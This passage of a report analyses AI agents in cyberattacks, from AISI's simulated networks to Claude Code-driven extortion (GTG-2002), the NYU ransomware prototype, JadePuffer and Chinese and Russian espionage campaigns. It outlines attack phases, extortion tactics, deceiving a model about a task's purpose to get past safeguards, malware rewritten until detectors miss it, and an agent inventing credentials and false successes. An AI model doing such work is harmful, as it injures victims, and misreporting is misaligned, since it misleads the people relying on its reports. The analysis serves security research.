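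GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt, the source of the five hours in the headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that compares making a test with passing it, and AISI did not report how long human attackers would need.

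The jump from a 0% to a 100% success rate probably exaggerates the difference between the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a smaller gain on its own scenarios, which also require an agent to carry out an attack from beginning to end and recover from failures. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. In a separate set of challenges on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard ones, but neither it nor its predecessor solved any in the most difficult category.

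AISI also misconfigured Zero Energy's network, which let the agents reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The agents still had no passwords, but in effect they started like an intruder who already has a foothold. In this respect, Zero Energy was closer to The Last Ones than AISI had planned. The next version will separately test a starting point outside the network and one inside it.

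### Defenders, ordinary networks and people

The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and an agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. A failed attempt there uses up only tokens, but in a company with a competent security team it may end the attack. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

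Zero Energy answers only part of that question. Its machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to them. The median attempt lasted 15 hours, which would give an attentive security team time to notice something, and the test cannot show whether the agents would have stayed hidden that long. RAND recommends adding active defenders to such tests, partly because the newest models may soon solve every range without them.

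Other features of Zero Energy made the attack easier. Its software lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had switched off one standard Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. The effect of the network's small size is less clear. It had no cloud services and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a real company, so the agents had less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI also cut off internet access, so the agents could not look anything up.

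AISI also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the scores show what the models can do without them. A member of the public using the models through OpenAI's service would encounter refusals and monitoring. OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and AISI considers its results consistent with that rating. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human partner could improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a person directing the attack.

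None of these scores measures persuasion, because the networks contain no real employees who could open a message, approve a request or grow suspicious. The phishing experiments went no further than the click, and on The Last Ones the agent starts with access to the network, so neither kind of test covers the step from a deceived employee to a compromised network. A model could do very well on a range and still write unconvincing emails, or the reverse. An AISI agent did try to deceive a real person in July 2026, but that was in a different test with open internet access.

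## Extortion: the 2025 campaign against 17 organisations and a university prototype

A criminal had used an agent to break into real networks and write to the people who ran them by August 2025, eight months before any model finished AISI's simulated network. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a single operator, whom the company calls GTG-2002, and estimates that the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which can run commands as well as write code. Security researchers call this way of working "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", which means telling a model in plain language what a program should do and having it write the code.

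Extortion gangs traditionally use ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the gang can demand money for the key. Some gangs later also threatened to publish files they had copied before encrypting them. GTG-2002 relied only on the threat to publish. The victims could still open their files, so the operator had to know what the stolen data contained and convince each victim that publishing it would do serious damage.

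### From stolen files to a ransom note

The operator gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions on preferred methods and priorities. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses and sorted the results by country and technology. During the break-ins, it surveyed the victims' networks, picked out the most important servers, collected passwords and helped the operator move to other systems. It also wrote malware and revised it when it failed.

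The agent then copied data from victims including a defence contractor, a financial institution and several healthcare providers. It extracted thousands of individual records from that data, containing social security numbers, bank details and medical information. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Most demands were between about $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher.

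For some victims, Claude Code wrote what it labelled a "profit plan". Anthropic published a simulated example for an organisation that depends on donations. The example lists the organisation's budget, cash, salaries and donors, then compares ways to make money, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling the data or blackmailing individual donors. It also includes income estimates and a recommendation about where to start.

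The ransom notes drew on the same analysis. They quoted exact financial figures and staff numbers, and their threats referred to the regulations for the victim's industry. Each gave a deadline of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that rose over time. The threats in the simulated note to a defence contractor include sending export-controlled documents to government agencies, competitors and the press.

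In this campaign, the agent's coding and its persuasive writing depended on each other. It could quote a victim's accounts because it had copied and read them. In the Braunschweig phishing study, by contrast, a longer profile of the recipient did not produce a better message. This may be because a phishing message tells a false story, which one wrong detail can expose. An extortionist who has the files makes a threat the victim can check, and every accurate figure is proof that the files were taken. If so, the agent's reading and sorting were more useful to the operator than its fluent prose.

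No published evidence shows how well the notes worked. Gizmodo reported that it was unclear how many victims paid or how much money the operator made.

### What the operator decided

The operator gave the agent its goal, its preferred methods and at least some of its access. In Anthropic's simulated summary of a session, the operator provides access details for company networks, asks the agent to repair attack tools and tells it to move to the next victim when it finishes. The operator also arranged to receive the money.

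Who made the decisions in between is less clear. Anthropic says Claude Code made tactical and strategic choices, including how to get into a network and which data to take. But it also says the agent gave "real-time assistance" during break-ins, which sounds more like helping a person carry them out. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, went further and told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop.

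Those descriptions imply quite different degrees of autonomy. The published details best fit the middle one, in which the agent did hands-on work at every stage while a person directed it. Anthropic's report does not specify how much the agent did between instructions.

The human operator's role may also explain how the campaign succeeded with a model from 2025, when models still failed at long attacks in tests. An operator can help the agent past an obstacle or give up and try another organisation, so the agent doesn't need to be able to finish every attack. GTG-2002 chose victims from the results of its scans, and the simulated summary includes a list of abandoned targets, whereas an agent on AISI's range has only one network to attack.

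Klein also said that one person could now do what had perhaps required a team. The scale of the campaign supports this if only one person ran it. Gizmodo quotes Klein as saying, more cautiously, that the campaign "appeared to come from" an individual outside the United States.

Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier (an automated filter) for this kind of activity and developed a second detection method. It also shared technical traces of the campaign with partners, but did not explain how it had found the campaign. Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted more than three months, so the operator may have been active for a long time before the ban. After the ban, the operator could still use the stolen data for blackmail without Claude.

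Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims, so nobody outside can match the case to a known breach and ask the victim what happened. It published only simulated versions of the notes and plans, and shared the technical traces only with partners.

### A program that sends its instructions to a model

In the same month, *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) described a program that could carry out much of an extortion attack with no person directing it. The researchers, at New York University, built it to study the threat before criminals did. The program contained plain-language instructions instead of the finished malicious code found in ordinary ransomware. As it ran, it sent these instructions to a language model, which wrote the code, and then executed the result.

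The program worked in four phases. The model first wrote code to survey the computer and list its files. It then picked out the files that looked sensitive and wrote code to read them. Next, it chose whether to copy, encrypt or destroy those files, and wrote the code to do so. Finally, it used what it had found to write a ransom note. When code failed, the model read the log and suggested a correction, and the program prompted the model for a new version. The researchers had fixed the order of the phases, so the model had much less freedom than an agent that plans its own attack.

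The researchers tested the program on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, all isolated from real networks. For each type of machine, they made ten sets of 200 to 500 files. Each set had ten sensitive files hidden among harmless ones. They used two open-weight models from OpenAI, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The program was already on the machine when each test began.

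| Measure, averaged over the three types of machine | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Files found in the first survey | 98% | 98% |
| Planted sensitive files identified | 63% | 69% |
| Runs in which it extracted information from the sensitive files | 93% | 23% |
| Chosen files successfully copied, encrypted or destroyed | 90% | 96% |
| Runs with a ransom note that the researchers rated successful | 100% | 100% |

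Finding the valuable files was the weakest part of the technical work. The larger model identified 83% of them on the personal computer but only 48% on the industrial controller. Raz and colleagues suggest that a tax return or a list of passwords is easy to recognise by name, while a controller's most important files may be configuration files with nothing private in them.

They also report a much higher score for this task, with the larger model succeeding in 29 of 30 runs. Success supposedly required finding all ten files, but the model could not have done that in 29 runs if it found only 69% of the files overall. The percentage of files found is the safer number because its definition is clear.

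The larger model extracted so little information because it usually refused to write code that would read private files. The refusals did not stop the attack. In one run, the model refused this step and then encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files. A safeguard applied to each request separately can block one step without preventing the damage.

That run also casts doubt on the perfect score for the ransom notes. Without the contents of the files, the model had too little information to tailor the note. Raz and colleagues acknowledge that it was not personalised, yet they rated the note in every run successful. The typical notes addressed the victim by name, listed the sensitive files and explained what to do next. Nobody outside the team received one, so the experiment did not measure whether the notes would frighten anyone into paying.

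The smaller model encrypted files in eight of ten runs on the company server, but its code matched the intended encryption method only once. Raz and colleagues expect that a modified decryption program could reverse most of the errors, though in rare cases the files might be lost for good, even if the victim paid.

A full run used about 23,000 tokens, which the researchers estimated would cost about $0.70 with a commercial model. They argue that such low costs could make small victims worth attacking, although gangs have preferred large ones and average payments have passed $2 million. But the $0.70 excludes breaking in, moving between machines, and negotiating and collecting the ransom, none of which the experiment included. As with the profit estimates for phishing, the researchers measured only the cheap part of the crime and had to guess the other costs.

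Because the model wrote new code each time, a defender could not rely on recognising a known malicious file. Raz and colleagues recommend watching for access to sensitive files, planting decoy files and controlling which programs may connect to outside language models.

### How the prototype entered the record as ransomware

A copy of the program reached VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files for analysis. The Slovak security company ESET found samples there without knowing where they came from. It named them PromptLock and announced on 27 August 2025 that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware (ESET, 2025).

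ESET had not seen PromptLock in any attack and thought it was probably a demonstration or unfinished work. After the New York researchers got in touch, it added a note on 3 September saying that their prototype "closely resembles" the samples. A university spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, for its article *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*, that ESET had picked up the sample by mistake. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the program does not work outside the laboratory.

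ESET's technical description was broadly right, and it identified the smaller of the two OpenAI models and the program's main functions. But a file on VirusTotal does not reliably show who made it or why, and a prototype that encrypts files and writes a ransom note looks much like a criminal's tool. ESET still maintains that the samples are the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That claim is defensible if "case" means a working program, but many readers would take it to mean a crime.

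Later catalogues handled the program differently. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) included PromptLock in a table of malware with new AI capabilities, alongside programs used in real attacks. Google labelled it experimental and a proof of concept but did not mention the university, so a reader who counts every entry in the table as an attack will include a university experiment. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of harm from AI, names the researchers and treats the program as a possible future danger.

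Analysts could take apart samples of PromptLock, which had no victims, whereas Anthropic reported many victims of GTG-2002 but released no original material for the public to examine.

### Malware that calls a model in real attacks

Real attackers had already used malware that calls a language model before ESET found PromptLock. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified a program called PROMPTSTEAL that the Russian state group APT28 was using against Ukraine. The program was disguised as an image generator. It prompted an open-weight model, hosted by an online service, to generate commands for collecting documents and information about the computer, then ran the commands and sent the results to the attackers.

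PROMPTSTEAL was much simpler than the university prototype. It ran the model's commands without checking them and never returned the results to the model, so the model could not correct a mistake or decide what to do next. A programmer could have written such commands in advance, so the case shows that attackers were willing to put a model inside their malware, but not that they needed one to carry out the theft.

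Google found another program, PROMPTFLUX, which was malware designed to rewrite its own code using the company's Gemini model. It was still in development and could not compromise a victim's network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. Google could not have done this to a program like the New York prototype, which used open-weight models on private hardware.

In the summer of 2026 the security company Sysdig reported a real attack that resembled the prototype more closely. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an agent that broke into a server used to build AI applications, searched it for passwords and then attacked a separate company database server. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals and several whole databases, and left a ransom note. Sysdig calls the attacker JadePuffer and considers this the first documented case of ransomware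 run by an agent.

Clark told CyberScoop that a person still chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, 2026). The agent also used a database password that it had not found during the attack, which Clark believes a person had obtained earlier.

Clark's evidence comes from the code and commands that Sysdig captured, because the company had no access to the records of whichever model ran the attack. The code contained long plain-language explanations, as model-written code often does. These are weak evidence that an agent ran the attack, because a person who pastes in code from a chatbot leaves the same explanations. The agent's response to failure is stronger evidence. When a login failed, it produced a specific correction within 31 seconds, and it fixed other errors in the same way. It also acted on text that the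 defenders had planted, which an ordinary scanning program would not have understood.

The model has not been identified. Within days, CyberScoop mistakenly reported evidence that several models had taken part, citing the access keys for several AI services that the agent had collected. Clark later explained that these keys were among the data the agent had stolen (Сизов, 2026, *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*).

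JadePuffer's note did not match what its code had done. The agent generated an encryption key but never saved it or sent it to the operator, so Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. According to a comment in the code, the deleted data had already been copied to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. The Bitcoin address in the note also appears as an example in technical documentation. The operator may have chosen it, since it belongs to a working account, but the agent may instead have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

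A gang that wants future victims to pay needs them to believe that payment will bring their files back. An agent that destroys data and then falsely promises to restore it undermines that belief, although the first victim can't know that the promise is false. GTG-2002's threat was sounder from the criminal's point of view because it relied on data that the operator held.

*JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a second JadePuffer campaign on 20 July, with ransomware built to destroy the files that make up AI models. The claim that an agent ran the first attack still rests on Sysdig's account. A Brandefense (2026) review updated in October found no confirmation from a government or other independent body. Criminals also continued to steal data for extortion, including in the ShinyHunters thefts reported that autumn.

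## The espionage campaign against about 30 organisations in 2025

Spies try to stay unnoticed, so the provider of an AI model may learn of an espionage campaign before the victims do. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, the tool that the extortionist GTG-2002 had also used. It traced the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. Its November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes attempts to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. A handful succeeded.

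Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, explained the attribution to Congress that December. He cited the network the group used to reach Claude, the group's choice of targets and its working habits, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The operators kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for Chinese national holidays. Office hours are weak evidence because China shares its time zone with Taiwan and Singapore, and they don't identify an employer. The network would be better evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details. China's foreign ministry replied that the company had accused it without evidence and that China opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to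 carry out cybercrimes*.

### What the agent did and what people decided

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases, and in the first one people did almost everything. They chose the targets and built the scaffolding, software that recorded each attack, moved it from phase to phase and connected Claude to a web browser and ordinary open-source security tools. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein calls building this software the hardest part of the system. Once it worked, an operator only had to enter a target and click a button.

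The group's main deception was to mislead the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic's account describes no phishing and no phase that depended on deceiving an employee. The group used the agent to find information and write code, but apparently not to persuade people.

In the second phase, Claude surveyed several targets at once, keeping its work on each one separate. It listed their systems, examined how they checked users' identities and looked for possible weaknesses. Anthropic calls this phase nearly autonomous, but Klein told CyberScoop that Claude then sent its list back to a person and started testing the systems only after that person had reviewed it.

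The third phase was the break-in. In Anthropic's example, Claude found a software flaw, researched it, wrote an exploit, tested it and reported the results. A person read the report and approved the attack. Claude then used the exploit to enter the network and began to survey it.

In the fourth phase, Claude collected login details, tested them across systems and worked out what each one gave access to. It used the results to decide which systems to access next. Anthropic is inconsistent about how much human approval this required. According to one passage, people had to authorise any use of stolen login details to move between systems, but according to another, they reviewed the details and had to authorise access only to particularly sensitive systems.

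Anthropic found that Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, Claude searched databases, extracted records, identified proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. In the report's example of such an operation, Claude also created an account that the group could use to get back in. A person approved the final choice of what to take, but in the same example Claude had already downloaded the data by then. Guru and colleagues later wrote that a person had directed the final transfer to the attackers' own machine.

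The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside the others. Claude kept notes on the systems it had found, the login details it had collected and the progress of each attack. One operator could therefore take over from another, and an attack could resume after a break of several days. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

### What the 80 to 90% estimate measures

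The best-known number from the campaign is Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, which the company has described in several ways. In the full report, it is a share of the "tactical work", meaning the hands-on steps of the attacks. In the shorter announcement with the same title, it is a share of the campaign. Graham told Congress that it was a share of the campaign's tasks, and also of the work that people previously had to do.

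The first description fits the evidence best. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity in its records. These measures of activity can't show how much each step mattered.

Suppose an intrusion takes 50 tasks. The agent does 45 of them, or 90%, and a person does the other five, including choosing the target and approving the attack. If the agent then runs another 45 scans that find nothing, its share rises to 90 of 95 tasks, or about 95%, although the attack is no further along. If the person refuses to approve the attack, it stops, although approval is only one of the original 50 tasks.

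Time gives a different percentage again. Anthropic's report includes approximate times for two examples:

| Example | Agent's work | Person's review | Agent's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a software flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | About 96–97% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | About 95–96% |

The last column compares the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other. By this measure, the agent did an even larger share of the work than Anthropic's headline figure. Its share of the most important decisions was much smaller, because people made the decision at every critical point. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six of these points in each attack.

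These percentages don't include the work of building the scaffolding, which Klein considered the hardest part. A group repeating the campaign from scratch would need people who could build it, even if they had little to do afterwards.

Graham also gave Congress a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human manager, which would make the agent's share of the labour ten elevenths, or 91%. The estimate is a more useful description of the campaign because it shows how much labour the group saved. But it depends on a guess about how many people it would have taken to do the same work without AI, and some of that work may have been useless.

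Anthropic argued that the pace of the operation "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". Its first announcement gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Even at the corrected speed, one person could not have typed each request. But three requests per second, spread over 30 targets, is one request per target every ten seconds, and ordinary scanning software works much faster without making any judgements. The pace shows that the work was automated, but only what the model did with the results can show whether it made useful choices.

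GTG-1002 gave its agent more autonomy than GTG-2002 seems to have done, but the campaign did not run unattended. The agent worked for hours between instructions and stopped for approval before the most consequential steps. Graham testified that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator".

### Invented passwords and failed break-ins

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham said it had also claimed successes that had not happened. The operators therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

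Some of these errors are quickly exposed, such as an invented password, which fails as soon as the agent tries it. But a false report that a document is secret, or that a break-in has succeeded, can mislead the operators until someone with the right expertise looks closely. It is hard to see how anyone could check hours of such work in the two to 20 minutes that Anthropic reports for human review. Either the operators checked less carefully than Anthropic suggests, or they spent more time on it than Anthropic could see.

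Most of the attempted break-ins failed. If "a handful" means five, about one in six of the roughly 30 targets was compromised. Some accounts of the campaign did not separate the organisations targeted from those breached. CyberScoop, for example, reported that the group had breached at least 30 organisations. At the congressional hearing, a representative described the campaign as an attack on the United States, although Graham's written testimony refers to "foreign governments and global companies".

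Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) raises the question of whether the group would have done better with more human involvement. Nobody can tell, because there is no comparable campaign without AI. A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little of an operator's time, and a spy agency may accept 25 failures to get into one government network. But if the failures alerted the targets, they hurt the campaign in a way that the time estimates leave out.

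The failures are consistent with AISI's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025, was reliable only on short tasks when it had a small token budget. An agent of that generation would often make mistakes when working for hours, and operators who reviewed its work regularly could correct some attacks and abandon others.

One of Anthropic's automated systems flagged the campaign within two weeks of the first attack the company could confirm. Employees then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as they found them. They informed the authorities and notified affected organisations where they thought it appropriate. The bans stopped GTG-1002 from using Claude as its agent, but could not remove intruders from networks they had already entered. Any team that had received access from the group could have continued until the victim shut it out.

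### Doubts about the evidence and Anthropic's motives

Many security specialists thought Anthropic had published too little for anyone to check its account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can look for in their own systems. Another researcher, who writes as djnn, complained that readers could not learn which tools the group had used, what it had stolen or who was at risk.

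The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts this with a report the security company Volexity published a month earlier about another group with suspected links to China. Volexity also concluded that the group was using language models. It published technical traces and explained its reasoning, which relied on a combination of signs, including nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaigns.

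Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements. Graham later told Congress under oath that these partners included other leading AI developers. Private sharing helps those partners defend themselves, but everyone else has to rely on Anthropic's account.

Publishing the indicators could have helped victims confirm a break-in, but it would not have settled how much of the work an agent had carried out. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked for more relevant evidence: which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had intervened and how reliable the results had been. Anthropic is well placed to answer, since it can see what its model did, but its report gives only summaries and approximate times.

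Other critics pointed out that Anthropic had something to gain. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulators would eliminate open-source models. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, because Meta had released open-weight models of its own. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* argues that the hackers' choice of Claude over a Chinese model was good advertising. At the hearing, Graham also used the campaign to argue for restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China.

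The Stack also recalled an earlier episode that gave reason for caution. In 2024, Anthropic's security chief said one of its models could identify complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". An outside researcher then found that the model had apparently invented both the vulnerability and the fix in the published example.

But the campaign also embarrassed Anthropic, which had to admit that spies had got past its safeguards and used its product against governments. The company also volunteered that the model had invented results and that most of the attacks had failed, which would be odd details to include in pure advertising. Its commercial interest is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the campaign did not happen.

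Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group with access to private models had little reason to use Claude, where an American company could monitor its activity. Saade suggested that the group wanted Washington to notice. This is possible, but it fits poorly with the considerable effort that, according to Graham, the group made to hide. Graham said the group used an American model because it was among the best available. That seems more likely, especially for a campaign that depended on coding, though this explanation also flatters Anthropic.

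### Was it new?

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Ars Technica compared AI with Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has automated parts of attacks for decades without making them much more severe. Beaumont similarly objected that the group had used existing tools and that defenders already had ways to detect the techniques.

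Anthropic partly agrees. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques, and the report says the group's own development work went into connecting existing tools. The disagreement is about whether those connections were new enough to matter.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* includes three academics' differing views of AI's role in the campaign. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks trivial but was worried that AI had largely coordinated them. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen saw a mixture of AI and human direction, and thought existing software and scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details plausible, including the invented results and the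 low success rate, but suspected that Anthropic had overstated the autonomy.

Outside the security profession, claims were often bolder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* announces a new era in cyber warfare and repeats that agents carried out up to 90% of the attack, but omits the qualifier "tactical". *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) argues more carefully that the targets were unremarkable and that the campaign was a turning point because AI agents did the work.

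Tentler's doubt now looks wrong as a general claim about models, because seven months after the campaign a Claude model completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack without human help. But that model was much stronger, so its success can't show how independently Claude worked in September 2025. The scaffolding better explains why the group got more from Claude than other people did. Its members had invested in software that connected the model to the right tools, and they could tolerate many failures.

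The campaign later received an entry in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, which lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. All of them cite the same Anthropic source, so the entry adds no independent evidence that Anthropic's account is true. It does show that specialists found the account detailed enough to classify, which partly answers the complaint that Anthropic's report lacked substance. The entry describes GTG-1002 as a "likely China nexus" actor, which is more cautious than Anthropic's own attribution.

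### Thirty techniques in one chain

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues gave the group GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score, although its range of techniques was similar to that of medium-risk accounts. They counted 30 techniques across 13 of the catalogue's 14 tactics (broad goals such as reconnaissance and lateral movement). The median account had used 16 techniques, but several low-risk accounts had used more than 30.

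The group stood out for how it linked the techniques. An attacker who asks a model for 30 separate pieces of advice still has to carry out each one, interpret the result and decide what to do next. GTG-1002's agent did much of this itself. It used a flaw in a public-facing server to reach internal systems, found login details there and used them to move further into the network. The catalogue numbers each of these techniques but has no number for an AI system that connects them.

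Guru and colleagues also give the best available reply to Mitrokotsa's point about scripts. They write that Claude changed its approach when it came across internal systems it had not expected, while an ordinary script can respond only to situations its programmer foresaw. This is more informative than the request rate because it concerns the choices made between steps. It is still Anthropic's own interpretation, and Klein, whose team did the original investigation, is one of the three authors.

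Linking the steps matters to defenders mainly because it leaves them less time. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, cited Verizon figures showing that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, with a median repair time of 32 days. In Anthropic's example, Claude went from surveying a target to a working exploit and a first look around the internal network in one to four hours. Each technique may be familiar and detectable, as Beaumont said, but if a security team takes a day to investigate an alert, the agent could finish several more steps in that time. Other groups have since adopted this way of working, including the Russian espionage group that Anthropic reported in September 2026.

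## The Russian espionage operation reported in September 2026

A Russian espionage group used LLM agents for research and coding, as the Chinese group had, and also for deception, according to a report Anthropic published on 10 September 2026. The agents built lists of targets from public information, helped build and run phishing operations, maintained malware and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The operation is the fullest published example of one operator combining these abilities.

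Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006. It says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. This attribution is more cautious than the one for the 2025 campaign, which the company linked to the Chinese state with high confidence. One operator spoke Russian, and the group's methods and targets resembled those of Russian state espionage. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

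### Targets and thefts

Anthropic found more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, surveyed or included in its plans. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and they included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The group did not necessarily break into all of them, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes a campaign that "hit" more than 20.

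The figure of "more than 20" organisations is also hard to reconcile with other details. The group scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, and the drone companies, hotel suppliers and foreign agencies that Anthropic also mentions bring the total above 30. The figure may leave out organisations that the group only scanned.

The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts, and took the full software development kit for a system that interprets images from a drone's camera. Over several days, the group worked out the system's design, parts and suppliers, and learned about a product the manufacturer had not announced.

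The group also took over WhatsApp accounts to gain access to private conversations, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It used flaws in camera services to watch customers' live video. Its largest theft by number of records was from a government technology authority in North Africa, where it stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies.

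The group targeted some people through a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or a service they trust. It first broke into at least three suppliers that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), published on 31 July, describes how the group redirected hotel guests to fake login pages or offered them malware disguised as a software update. According to Anthropic, the group combined guest records from the hotels with data from guests' devices to decide whom to pursue further. It was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

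### What the agents did and what people decided

| Stage | Work done with AI agents | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Surveyed email and remote-access systems, gathered public information and built target lists for phishing | A person chose the targets |
| Phishing | Helped set up websites and servers, sent emails and watched for successful break-ins | Largely automated; a person revised the agents' instructions |
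| Work inside a network | Ran commands, collected login details and moved between systems | The agents worked under a person's direction |
| Keeping access | Renewed stolen access to accounts and maintained malware | Some of this ran with no human involvement |
| Collection | Copied and organised stolen data | Partly automated; people reviewed the results |

Anthropic says that a person made each targeting decision, but that in the phishing work people stepped in mainly to refine the written instructions the agents followed. Both can be true if a person chose a target at the start and the agents then did most of the work. One human decision could then lead to many actions by the agents, but Anthropic does not report how many.

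Anthropic's account also doesn't estimate the share of the work done by AI, which was 80 to 90% in the Chinese campaign. A more serious omission is the agents' error rate. The account doesn't mention invented results like those in the Chinese campaign, and readers can't tell whether newer models produced fewer of them.

At about four characters per token, 100 gigabytes of plain text would be roughly 25 billion tokens, or 250 times what AISI allows for one attempt at its simulated company network. Mailboxes contain many attachments, so the actual amount of text was probably much smaller, but the agents probably still used ordinary search software to narrow down the files before the model read any of them. The agents would still have saved the group a lot of work, because otherwise somebody would have had to write the searches and adjust them for each victim.

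The evidence is weakest for persuasive writing. Anthropic describes automated systems for registering web addresses, preparing servers and sending emails, but doesn't say whether Claude wrote the emails. It also gives no click rates, so readers can't compare how well this phishing worked with how well the tailored emails did in the Braunschweig experiment.

The wording may have mattered less here than in those emails. The group mainly got into accounts by tricking people into approving an intruder's login on a genuine sign-in page. Microsoft suggests that the request may have seemed more legitimate to people who saw it while connecting to a hotel's Wi-Fi. If so, a well-timed request could succeed without personal details about the recipient.

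Midnight Blizzard had used this kind of phishing since August 2024, according to Microsoft, which does not consider the technique fundamentally new.

This case gives only limited support to Anthropic's claim, which it also bases on other cases in the report, that campaigns against many victims no longer need teams of skilled people. An operation run by a state intelligence service may well have had such a team, and Anthropic mentions "one of the operators" without saying how many there were. The case is good evidence that skilled spies found agents useful, but much weaker evidence that an unskilled person could have done the same.

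The group also carried out its operation without the Mythos models, Anthropic's strongest, which had done so well on AISI's simulated networks. All the cyber operations in the report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. As in the 2025 extortion campaign, people directed the model, so it did not have to finish a long attack alone.

### Detection, revision and the cost to defenders

When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents revised it. The agents were set up to repeat this until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic argues that such a loop has shifted the burden back onto defenders.

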